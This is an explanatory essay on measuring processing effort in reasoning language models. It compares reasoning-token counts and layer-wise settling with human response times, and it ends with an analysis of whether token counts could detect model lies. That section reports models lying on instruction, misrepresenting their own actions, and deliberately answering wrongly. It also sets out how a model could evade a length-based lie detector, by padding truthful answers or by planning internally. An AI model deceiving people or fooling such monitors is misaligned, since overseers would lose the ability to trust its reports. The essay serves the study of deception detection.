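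A response can have a lower ratio of deep-thinking tokens than another but contain more of them. In the paper's example, a wrong response to a geometry problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, while a correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent. The wrong response therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If each deep-thinking token represents extra effort, the wrong response took over five times as much of it.

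The best evidence that the ratio is informative comes from choosing among responses to the same problem, which rules out differences between problems as the cause. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 examination, this was 94.7 percent accurate and used half as many tokens as a vote among all 48, which was 92.7 percent accurate. Choosing by the model's confidence gave 87.3 percent. But the examination has only 30 problems, so the gain over the full vote is less than one problem. Confidence also did slightly better on the science questions. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with keeping a random half, which would have saved about as many tokens.

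### Useful work, conflict or difficulty

Chen and colleagues treat late settling as productive thought because responses with more of it are more often correct. Hu and colleagues associate it with conflict between answers and with questions that people find hard. If late settling only indicated difficulty, we would expect responses with more of it to be wrong more often.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Time to decision measures when the right answer takes the lead for good, so a wrong final answer gets the latest possible time. This links late settling to difficulty by definition. The deep-thinking ratio measures agreement with the model's final prediction, right or wrong. It is also an average over a response, so long stretches of routine text lower it. If models write more routine text on hard problems, the ratio will fall on those problems even if the difficult steps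 settle just as late.

The two measures also give different results for which words settle late. The word "and" settled early in Chen and colleagues' example, but Riccio and Maturo, comparing equally surprising words in OneStop, found it among the most common words that GPT-2 XL resolves late. They suggest that predicting such a word depends on the wider context because the nearby words aren't enough. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they controlled for surprisal and tracked the probability of one word instead of the whole prediction. A claim that a token "needed more layers" therefore means little without the definition of settling it uses.

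Conflict is the easiest of the three interpretations to test, because it requires a particular rival word. If a model first gives Chicago the higher probability and then switches to Springfield, the change of mind is large. But the prediction can settle just as late without a change of mind, if probability shifts slowly to Springfield from hundreds of possible words. Settling depth alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to report change of mind as well.

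Showing that the late layers do useful work is harder. A prediction may settle late because the last layers solve part of the problem, or because they raise the probability of an answer that already ranked first. Layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues support the second explanation for ordinary pretrained models, suggesting that later layers mainly refine the prediction.

Riccio and Maturo propose varying the computation that a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. For example, a researcher could ask for the capital of Illinois, and then for the capital of the state whose largest city is Chicago, which requires an extra fact. If the model gave Springfield the same final probability both times but settled on it at a later layer for the second question, the delay couldn't come from a difference in surprisal. The researcher would still need a control question that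 mentions Chicago without adding a step, because the name alone could push the model toward the wrong answer.

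## Reasoning length: the model's counterpart of response time

Reasoning models make another pass through the network for each reasoning token they write before answering, so the amount of computation varies with the input. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, or roughly 74 billion arithmetic operations. Writing 500 reasoning tokens therefore takes about 37 trillion operations, and writing 5,000 takes about 370 trillion, not counting attention.

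The number of reasoning tokens is therefore the closest thing a model has to a response time. But extra computation counts as processing effort only if the problem required it. A model that writes 5,000 tokens when 500 would have been enough has done ten times the arithmetic on a problem that may be easy.

### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 generated on the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they didn't time the model because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

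The original experiment used seven tasks. The number of ARC puzzles in the table comes from Han-yu Wang (2026), *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, and the other numbers come from Hu and Wang (2026), *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Both papers reuse tasks from the original experiment.

| Task | What the problem asks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | The result of a short calculation | 84 |
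| Arithmetic in words | The same, spelled out | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Whether a conclusion follows | 32 |
| Logic | Whether statements are consistent | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | How two things compare, given how each compares with a third | 84 |
| Intuitive reasoning | What happened or why in a short story | 144 |
| ARC puzzles | The rule that turns one coloured grid into another | 400 |

The model generated more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang report an average correlation of .57 within a task, so token counts account for about a third of the variance in response times. Across tasks, the correlation between average token counts and average response times was .97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles took the most of both. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

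The .97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on seven points and the tasks differ in much besides difficulty. For example, people solve an ARC puzzle by editing a grid, often with dozens of actions, so part of their time goes into entering the answer. The correlations within tasks are better evidence, but they vary a lot and were only .43 for syllogisms and .27 for relational reasoning.

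DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1, is a useful control. On the ARC puzzles, Wang found rank correlations of .16 to .30 between human times and the token counts of five reasoning models. For V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, the correlation was −.05. So, at least on this task, not every language model produces longer output on problems that people find hard.

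### Three objections

In 2026 *PNAS*, which had published the paper, printed three critical letters with a reply to each. Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and used the analogy of a bird and a car. Both take longer over a longer journey, for example, but that is no evidence that the car has wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity worth explaining, and that the similarity need not extend to the algorithm. Surprisal theory can be defended in much the same way using Marr's levels. On this defence the correlation still stands, but we can't use human thinking to infer the steps inside the model.

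Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, went further by changing how much OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks. In one condition, they removed the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five tasks. They also compared 12 additions with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over two digits, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. They argue that developers train reasoning models on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. A model could then reproduce the lengths without putting more work into the harder problems.

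De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and does track the complexity of arithmetic problems, though very easy problems all need so few tokens that differences between them are hard to see. Reasoning models also get nearly all of the arithmetic problems right, which may be why extra tokens don't improve accuracy. But near-perfect accuracy doesn't explain away the condition without reasoning. If the model answers just as well with no reasoning tokens, its answers don't depend on the tokens it normally writes for those problems.

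In the third letter, Yueqing Hu asked whether the written reasoning counts as effort at all or is a "performative scaffolding", meaning text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully recording how it reaches the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict human effort. People's own accounts of their thinking aren't fully faithful either. The length of the text does seem to be a separate matter from its content.

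Some models do better on certain tasks when they write meaningless filler tokens before answering, because each token gives the network another pass. How sensible a reasoning step looks therefore doesn't show whether the model did computation there that the answer needed.

### Changing the budget

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much they reason. If token counts follow human response times at only one setting, the match might be an artifact of that setting. Hu and Wang ran two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on every task except the ARC puzzles.

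The effort setting barely changed the match with human response times. Correlations between tasks were .89 at all three settings, and the average within tasks was almost identical. But the setting also barely changed the token counts. On arithmetic, the models wrote practically the same amount at high effort as at low, and the differences elsewhere were modest. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how changes in length affect the match. The Bayes factors, at about 0.42, are also inconclusive. The data are roughly 2.4 times as probable if the setting has no effect as if it has one, and by convention even moderate evidence requires a ratio of 3.

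Hu and Wang infer that the effort setting caps length, and that the model learned in training how much to write for each kind of problem. That may be true of GPT-OSS on short problems, but not of reasoning models generally. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, the estimated cost of GPT-5's reasoning on a decision task rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort, and about 100-fold from minimal to medium.

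Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier problems with harder ones: addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that required it, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Because the three settings produced nearly the same reasoning, these comparisons are closer to 16 separate tests than 48, but the direction is consistent. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference.

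All of this also fits Vankov and colleagues' explanation, since a model that had learned suitable lengths from its training examples would show the same results. Better evidence against their explanation comes from earlier work by Yueqing Hu and others on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. The smaller models still wrote at length, but the average correlation between their reasoning length and human response times was .34, compared with .64 for the larger models. Copying long solutions apparently isn't enough to get the lengths right, though the smaller models may have been too weak to learn the pattern.

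### Problems that don't look hard

A model might also recognise difficult logic problems by their form. For example, it could write more whenever it sees a phrase like "Some A are not B", which looks harder than "All A are B". *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore used abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The answer, and how hard it is to find, can't be told from the problem's form.

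The experiment had 160 such problems and 120 participants, each of whom answered 40. Prompt length was a serious confound, because it correlated .67 with response time. If token counts correlated .5 with prompt length, they would correlate about .33 with response time even if nothing else linked the two. Arthur removed the part of each measure that prompt length predicted and correlated what was left.

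| Model | Correlation with human time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | .55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .41 |
| Qwen3-235B | .36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .33 |
| Kimi K2 | .30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | .26 |
| Qwen3-32B | .23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | .20 |

The match holds after the control, so it isn't just because longer problems take longer to read. The best model explains about 35 percent of the variance that any predictor could explain, given the noise in the human data. However, the gap between R1 and V3 was not statistically significant. An ordinary model told to think step by step also writes somewhat more on the problems that slow people down, and Arthur suggests that general knowledge may be enough for everyday scenarios like these.

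The same experiment helps with the dispute over accuracy. Extra reasoning seems to help when a problem still needs working out, but an average over mostly easy problems hides this. On the 52 problems that people found hardest, GPT-OSS-20B solved 36 at high effort and 28 at low. Across all the problems, it solved 86 percent at high effort and 83 percent at low, a small difference that, taken alone, looks like further support for Vankov and colleagues.

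Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found the same on a much larger scale, with 820 problems written by experts. Raising the reasoning setting improved several models' scores as much as switching to a different frontier model would have, although the gains shrank at the top settings. Harder problems also drew longer responses from essentially every model. The study measured difficulty by the models' own scores, so token count tracks what is hard for models as well as what is slow for people. The token count included the prompt, which may explain a little of the trend.

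### Why failures run long

Longer answers to the same problem usually aren't right more often, which suggests that length doesn't measure useful work. In Chen and colleagues' tests of the deep-thinking ratio, longer responses tended to be less accurate. *How AI agents search* describes a similar but weak tendency among models that look up information. In most configurations, correct answers came with shorter records of searching.

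Such results can arise simply because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. Wang controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem in data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The invented numbers below illustrate what Wang found on the ARC puzzles.

| | Easy puzzle, solved | Easy puzzle, failed | Hard puzzle, solved | Hard puzzle, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
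| Person | 40 s | 32 s | 120 s | 96 s |
| Model | 1,000 tokens | 1,250 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 3,750 tokens |

The person and the model both take three times as long on the hard puzzle as on the easy one, so a correlation across puzzles would be high. On either puzzle, though, the person spends less time on a failed attempt than on a successful one, while the model writes more. In the real data, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones.

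This is partly because people give up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. A short response time can therefore mean the puzzle was easy or the person stopped trying. The models kept writing, and their failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", even after Wang controlled for length.

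The pattern is clearest on the ARC puzzles and similar but weaker on intuitive reasoning. On relational reasoning, the models' successful attempts were longer than the failed ones in one analysis and shorter in another, with only five to eight errors per model. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each problem, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't, after allowing for how much each usually writes. It can't show whether one model's longer attempts at a puzzle fail more often than its shorter ones.

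Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested how hesitation words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" affect a model's responses. They used a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as its right ones. When they made the model much less likely to write them, its responses to a set of mathematics problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy barely changed. In another test, they inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions. Some of a response's length can therefore come from one hesitation word making others more likely, regardless of what the problem requires.

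### What training does to length

A common way of training reasoning models makes such habits likely. The model writes several responses to a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the probability of every token in a response according to

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two of four responses are correct, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the others. Every token in a correct response gets the same +1, whether it is part of the step that solved the problem or a needless "wait". Ding and colleagues changed this rule so that training discouraged unproductive hesitation. The model then used 6 to 20 percent fewer tokens on problems that were no easier than before, and its scores improved.

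Learned lengths can also be wrong for the problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the sum. The second task includes the first, so it can't need less work. The researchers who found this blame training examples that follow no rule about how long to think.

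A raw token count can't show that one model worked harder than another, because the two models may have learned different habits or be running at different settings. They also split text into tokens differently, so the same written reasoning can have different token counts.

### Reasoning without visible text

A model can also work on a problem without writing anything down. In the experiment by Vankov and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well on most tasks without written reasoning as with it. Arthur cites work by Hao and others, who trained language models to reason in internal vectors instead of words.

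This weakens token count as a measure in two ways. A newer model may write less than an older one because it finds the problem easier or because it does more of the same work inside each pass, and researchers can't tell which from the count. And if a model answers most problems in a set without writing out any reasoning, they can't use the count to rank those problems by difficulty. They would then have to go back to signals from inside the network, such as settling depth.

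### Many problems or a single answer

Token count works best for ranking problems by difficulty within one model at one setting, with prompt length controlled. Because a model's output is partly random, averaging the count over several attempts improves the measure, much as testing many people does for response times. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between token count and human response times rose from .41 to about .55.

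That randomness is also large enough that a single count means little. On a typical problem, the logarithm of GPT-OSS-20B's token count had a standard deviation of 0.42 between runs. If these are natural logarithms, an answer of 1,500 tokens to a problem that usually takes 1,000 is not unusual. DeepSeek-R1 varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.20, but a difference of a fifth could still easily be chance. An unusually long answer might result from a hard problem, a wrong turn or a run of "wait"s, and its length alone isn't enough to tell which.

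Wang proposes an experiment to measure how much of a model's reasoning a problem requires. Researchers would give the same model the same problem under randomly assigned token limits, collect many answers at each limit, and see how the chance of a correct answer changes. If that chance rose until 2,000 tokens and then stayed flat, while unrestricted answers ran to 5,000, the problem would have required only the first 2,000 tokens, and the other 3,000 would not have improved the answer.

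## Deception: does lying cost a model more?

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and many psychologists attribute the delay to extra mental effort. If lying also requires more processing in language models, a signal such as reasoning length might reveal a lie to someone who doesn't know the right answer and can't read the model's reasoning.

### What lying costs people

According to the cognitive-load theory of lying, a truthful person only has to recall the answer, while a liar also has to keep it in mind to avoid contradictions, stop it from slipping out, and think of something else to say. Liars may also monitor their own behaviour and the listener's reaction. An older theory holds that liars give themselves away through stress, but honest people also feel stress when they fear that nobody will believe them.

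*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 experiments in which a computer timed 3,307 people as they lied and told the truth. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The gap was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test, a common design in which people answer the same questions both ways, and a cue such as the colour of the question tells them when to lie. It was 49 milliseconds in tests where people deny recognising something, such as a detail of a crime. The standardised effect was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

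An effect of 1.05 means that the average slowdown is slightly larger than its standard deviation across people. If slowdowns are normally distributed, about 85 percent of people are slower when they lie. But this compares each person's lies with their own truthful answers, averaged over many trials. People differ much more in general speed than in how much lying slows them. In most of the designs, a person's average times for lies and truths correlated at about .88, which makes the slowdown only about half the standard deviation of people's average times. Without a person's truthful answers for comparison, a slow answer could reflect either a lie or that person's usual speed.

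Tests that compare a person's answers with each other can do much better. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* describes a mock-crime experiment by Seymour and colleagues in which response times to crime details and irrelevant words were enough to identify 89 percent of the guilty participants.

The gap nearly disappears in conversation. Two earlier meta-analyses of interviews found effects of 0.02 and 0.13, and a third, cited in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, found 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues blame poor measurement, since interviewers often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and didn't ask people to hurry.

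Lying takes longer than telling the truth partly because people have to choose a lie. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed students a coloured square and told them to name its colour truthfully or falsely. With two colours, only one lie was possible, and lies took 53 milliseconds longer than truths. With three colours, students had to choose between two lies, and the gap grew to 129 milliseconds. In a further experiment, adding a third possible lie made no significant difference. Having to choose therefore seems to add time regardless of the number of lies available, and it accounted for more than half of the gap in the three-colour task.

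### Practice, motivation and countermeasures

Practice makes lying easier. Williams and colleagues cite a 1981 review in which lies took longer only when people hadn't rehearsed them. In *When deception becomes easy*, people took 1,410 milliseconds to answer truthfully and 1,577 to lie, but the gap depended on how often they had to lie during the experiment.

Motivation can also shrink the gap. Suchotzki and colleagues found a smaller effect in studies that told people to lie as convincingly as possible. In 17 other studies, people learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. The effect in those studies was only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a virtual-reality airport described in *Jumping the gun*, people who lied to a security officer about some of their belongings even gave their false answers faster than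 their true ones.

Some interviewers try to widen the gap by making the interview harder (for example, by asking for a story in reverse order), encouraging people to say more, and asking unexpected questions. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) reported that these techniques raised accuracy at judging whether someone was lying from 56 to 71 percent. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the data in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that accuracy in the ordinary interviews was unusually low and that the best results came from the least reliable data. The first objection has some force, because only 47 percent of lies were detected in the ordinary interviews, which is worse than guessing. Vrij and colleagues rejected the criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* and described both analyses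 as showing a modest improvement.

Later work supports a modest improvement at best. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, found that people judging such interviews were right 60 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for bias. Accuracy was 76 percent for those who knew which cues to look for and 52 percent for the rest. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, combined 21 response-time studies that gave people an extra mental load. People were again faster when telling the truth, but there was no evidence that the load widened the gap.

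### Eye movements during a lie test

*Lyin' Eyes* (Cook, Hacker and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ocular-motor deception test, the closest human precedent for using reading measures to detect lies. People read true-or-false statements on a screen and press a key to answer, while an eye tracker records their fixations and pupil size.

*Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (Kircher and Raskin, 2016) describes a typical experiment. Some participants steal $20 from a secretary's purse and then try to appear innocent. Everyone reads 48 statements five times each. A third concern the cash, a third concern the theft of an exam, and the rest are neutral. Innocent participants should react similarly to the statements about the cash and the exam, while guilty participants should react differently to those about the cash.

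The guilty participants' pupils widened more for statements about the cash, as the theory predicts, though by less than a tenth of a millimetre. But they also read those statements faster and with fewer fixations, although the test's developers had expected slower reading. Kircher and Raskin now think that guilty people put more effort into answering these statements quickly and accurately, which is plausible because the instructions warn people that they will fail if they don't. If they are right, greater effort can make reading either slower or faster, so researchers have to measure the direction of the effect. In *Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking*, people who lied on questionnaires made more and longer fixations, and their pupils also widened.

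The test classified about 86 percent of people correctly in the mock-crime experiments, or 83 percent among people whose data hadn't been used to build the scoring formula. In a study of minor security violations among 60 government employees, accuracy fell to 65 percent, and the test caught only half of the guilty. That study offered no reward for passing and relied on the employees' own reports of what they had done, so it may underestimate the test's accuracy. But Kircher and Raskin have a financial interest in the company that sells the test. According to a later eye-tracking study, *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, researchers have yet to develop reliable lie detection.

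### The argument for models

To apply the theory to language models, we need five premises:

1. A model that lies has the true answer available.
2. The model would normally give that answer, so it has to override this tendency to say something false.
3. Overriding it takes more processing than answering the same question truthfully.
4. The extra processing raises a signal that someone can measure.
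5. Other causes of a high signal are rare, or the person measuring it can correct for them.

A model that is mistaken rather than lying doesn't have the true answer available, so its error need not involve extra processing. A detector that works only on lies will therefore miss many false statements.

Developers train most chatbots to be honest, so telling the truth is plausibly their default. But training can also make a particular false answer the default, much as people find a lie easier to tell after rehearsing it.

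A language model does the same amount of computation in a single forward pass whether it lies or tells the truth, so any extra effort within that pass could appear only as something like conflict between possible answers. A reasoning model can also write more before it answers. But hard questions also increase both conflict and length, so a measurement has to separate the effect of lying from the effect of difficulty.

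### Truth-tellers, liars and bullshitters

The most direct test so far is an experiment by Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a rule, some asked about facts such as how most people define fraud, and some asked what a person should do. They gave the questions to three reasoning models: Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

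Each model answered as a truth-teller, as a liar ("someone who always says what is actually false"), and as a "bullshitter", who answers without caring whether the answer is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word in a similar sense. In every role, the model had to think step by step and then output a single letter. The researchers repeated each question 11 to 20 times per role, depending on the model, and left out truthful answers from the liar and false ones from the truth-teller.

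They expected the liar to use the most reasoning tokens and the bullshitter the fewest, since someone who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out or suppress it. The table shows the typical number of tokens each role used for every 100 the truth-teller used.

| Model | Truth-teller | Liar | Bullshitter | Bullshitter's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100 | 111 | 110 | 12% |
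| GPT-OSS | 100 | 204 | 207 | 76% |
| Qwen | 100 | 313 | 405 | 41% |

All three models used fewer tokens to tell the truth than to lie. Gemma used 10 percent fewer, GPT-OSS 51 percent fewer and Qwen 68 percent fewer. Gemma's figure probably understates the difference because the comparison of token counts leaves out answers given without any reasoning. These made up 28 percent of Gemma's answers in the truth-teller role and 6 percent in the liar role.

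The gap was similar for all three kinds of question in GPT-OSS but not in Gemma. When lying, Gemma used 23 percent more tokens on questions about applying a rule but showed no significant difference on factual questions. Morales and colleagues suggest that factual questions took too few steps for a difference to appear.

The results for the bullshitter role contradict the hypothesis that lying takes extra tokens because the model has to suppress the truth. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, so the role should have taken fewer tokens than lying. Instead, Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens as when they lied, and Qwen used 29 percent more.

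This result may still be compatible with cognitive-load theory, because the models didn't really behave as if they were indifferent to the truth. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. GPT-OSS chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, so it apparently still worked out the truth and usually gave it. Gemma chose it only 12 percent of the time, which looks more like lying. The instructions to disregard the truth and to think carefully also conflicted, and some of the written reasoning mentions this. The bullshitter was therefore a poor control for lying. But GPT-OSS's result still shows that a model can use many extra tokens while mostly giving correct answers.

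### Choice, strange roles and honesty training

The liar's extra tokens have at least three possible explanations besides the effort of suppressing the truth.

The simplest explanation is that each question had one true option and three false ones. A truth-teller is done after finding the right answer, but a liar still has to choose one of the others. In the written reasoning, the liars sometimes picked arbitrarily, sometimes ranked the false options, and sometimes looked for the most convincing one. Students in the experiment by Williams and colleagues also took longer when they had a choice of lies.

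The number of options alone can produce a pattern similar to the one in the table. A truth-teller who knows the answer has no uncertainty. A liar who chooses at random among three options has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of uncertainty, and a bullshitter who chooses at random among all four has 2 bits. If token counts rose with uncertainty, the truth-teller would use the fewest tokens and the bullshitter the most. Qwen follows this order, and so do the other two models, except that they use about as many tokens when lying as when bullshitting. The bullshitters didn't choose evenly, so the calculation can't explain the data exactly, but it shows why each role needs the same number of options.

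The liar role was also less familiar than the truthful one. A chatbot answers truthfully in most conversations, so being told to do so changes little, whereas playing a liar raises questions about what the role requires. Qwen's reasoning sometimes addressed whether a liar has to choose the false option or whether the role applies only to what the liar says. Gemma's reasoning sometimes ended with a check that the answer suited a liar. An unusual role that required honesty might produce similar reasoning.

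Finally, the instruction to lie conflicts with training that rewards honesty. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included speculation that the role was a test of its safety rules. This explanation is closer to the theory because it involves overriding a truthful default, but the extra tokens may go toward deciding whether to follow the instruction rather than constructing the lie. A model trained without a preference for honesty would not have this conflict and might lie without the extra tokens.

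Morales and colleagues acknowledge all of these possibilities except the number of options itself, but they give too few examples of written reasoning to show how much each one contributes. They also cite Taylor and Bergen's analysis of four models, including GPT-OSS-120B. These models wrote longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive, which makes it less likely that unfamiliar roles explain everything. But models may misrepresent their actions more often in difficult situations, and the difficulty itself could lengthen the reasoning.

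Deception can make a model's visible answer shorter. In a 2024 hackathon project that Morales and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5-turbo, which has no separate reasoning stage, produced fewer tokens when it was deceptive. If deception made a model's reasoning longer but its answer shorter, a detector based on total output could miss the effect.

### Signals inside the network

Token counts can't show whether a truthful answer competed with a false one inside the model. The internal signals from earlier sections could help, but each has a problem when used to study lies.

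Surprisal and output entropy depend on how many false answers are available. Suppose a model follows an instruction to lie about a four-option question and gives each false option a probability of one third. Its answer then has a surprisal of 1.6 bits, while a confident truthful answer has a surprisal near zero. The difference would be the same even if suppressing the truth took no extra processing. With only one false option, a model told to lie could be as certain of its answer as one told to be truthful.

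Attention entropy may rise when a model is told to lie because it has to attend to both the question and the instruction. But a model told to answer in French would also have to attend to both, so higher entropy wouldn't be specific to lying.

Competition between answers across layers is closer to what the theory describes. If a model lies and says the capital of Illinois is Chicago, Springfield might lead in the middle layers before Chicago overtakes it. When a model answers truthfully, Chicago can lead first and Springfield can overtake it. The prediction settles late in both cases, so settling depth doesn't distinguish the lie from the truth. The direction of the switch does, but interpreting it requires already knowing that Springfield is correct, and anyone who knows that can detect the lie from the answer itself.

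Timing is another problem in reasoning models. Once a model has written that it will choose option A, predicting the letter A is easy, whether or not A is true. The final answer may then settle early and have low surprisal, even if the model's reasoning went back and forth at length over what to say. Researchers would need to measure conflict while the model is deciding, which may be thousands of tokens earlier.

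Where a lie arises in a model is easier to study than how much effort it takes. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell and others used probing and patching to study instructed dishonesty on true-or-false questions. Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. It could also test whether conflict between the true and false answers affects how much effort a lie takes. If replacing the activations that favour the true answer shortened the model's reasoning when it lied, the model would have been using tokens to overcome those activations.

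### Why there may be no general signal

Even a reliable sign of one kind of lie may not work for others. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish several kinds of deception by analogy. A stick insect deceives predators by its appearance alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe. Smith and colleagues are mainly interested in the last kind, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

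A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum. It may have learned a fixed response to the name, without any plan to mislead Alice. Smith and colleagues expect this kind of simple deception to depend on different mechanisms in different cases, so a detector that works on one case may not work on another.

They also imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might deceive people, but nothing about how the table stores or retrieves them would distinguish the lies. Their point is about whether lies share an internal pattern. The same reasoning applies to effort, because looking up a stored falsehood takes no more work than looking up a stored truth. Real models aren't lookup tables, but a falsehood that a model has repeated throughout its training may be almost as easy to produce as a truth.

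Smith and colleagues accept that current models mostly still have to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deceptive plan. This uses tokens, so reasoning length might detect such plans across models even if it missed simple lies. The method would stop working if models learned to plan within a single pass or in internal vectors. A model could also pad its truthful answers so that its lies no longer stood out, much as people beat response-time tests by slowing down when they tell the truth.

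Researchers also need examples of lies to test a detector on, and these are hard to identify. A model told to play a liar may not be trying to fool the user, just as an actor playing one isn't trying to fool the audience. In one test scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and assured the President that a facility was secure. It added stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. Morales and colleagues explicitly asked for role play, so their experiment is better evidence about the processing effort of stating falsehoods on request than about the effort of deceiving someone.

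Other apparent lies have different explanations. When a user claimed to need the answer to a multiple-choice biology question to build a weapon, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer, then told the user it had done so to disrupt the plan. Gemini, when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its false statement wasn't a lie.

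Written reasoning can provide clearer labels because it sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive. But writing out the plan tends to make the reasoning longer. If researchers count only these cases as lies, a detector based on token counts will seem to work better than it would on lies with no written plan.

### From an average difference to a detector

Morales and colleagues compared averages over thousands of answers and did not test whether token count can identify an individual lie. A rough calculation suggests that the results of such a test would differ greatly between their models.

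Suppose we know how many tokens a model typically uses to answer a particular question truthfully, and we flag answers that use many more. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of the token count has a standard deviation of 0.42 across runs, as Arthur found for GPT-OSS-20B on everyday reasoning problems. A threshold that flags 10 percent of truthful answers would then be about 1.7 times the typical count. If the logarithm varies by the same amount for lies, this threshold would flag about 15 percent of Gemma's lies, 66 percent of GPT-OSS's and 92 percent of Qwen's.

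These figures are optimistic, because in practice nobody knows how many tokens a truthful answer to a new question typically takes. Suppose a model takes 300 tokens to answer an easy question truthfully, 600 to lie about it, and 2,000 to answer a hard question truthfully. A detector that flags answers over 500 tokens would catch the lie but also flag the truthful answer to the hard question, while one with a threshold of 2,500 would flag neither and so miss the lie.

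A reasonably good detector would still produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose 1 percent of answers are lies, and a detector catches 80 percent of lies but also flags 10 percent of truthful answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 80 |
| Truthful answers | 9,900 | 990 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged answers, about 7 percent, are lies. A flag is therefore not proof of a lie, but it is useful for choosing which answers to examine, since a flagged answer is about seven times as likely to be a lie as one picked at random. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, about 45 percent of flagged answers would be lies.

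A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the second detector were independent and of the same quality, both checks would flag 64 lies and 99 truthful answers, so 39 percent of the answers flagged by both would be lies. Rerunning the model and counting its tokens again would help much less. If a hard question raised the first count, it will probably raise the second too.

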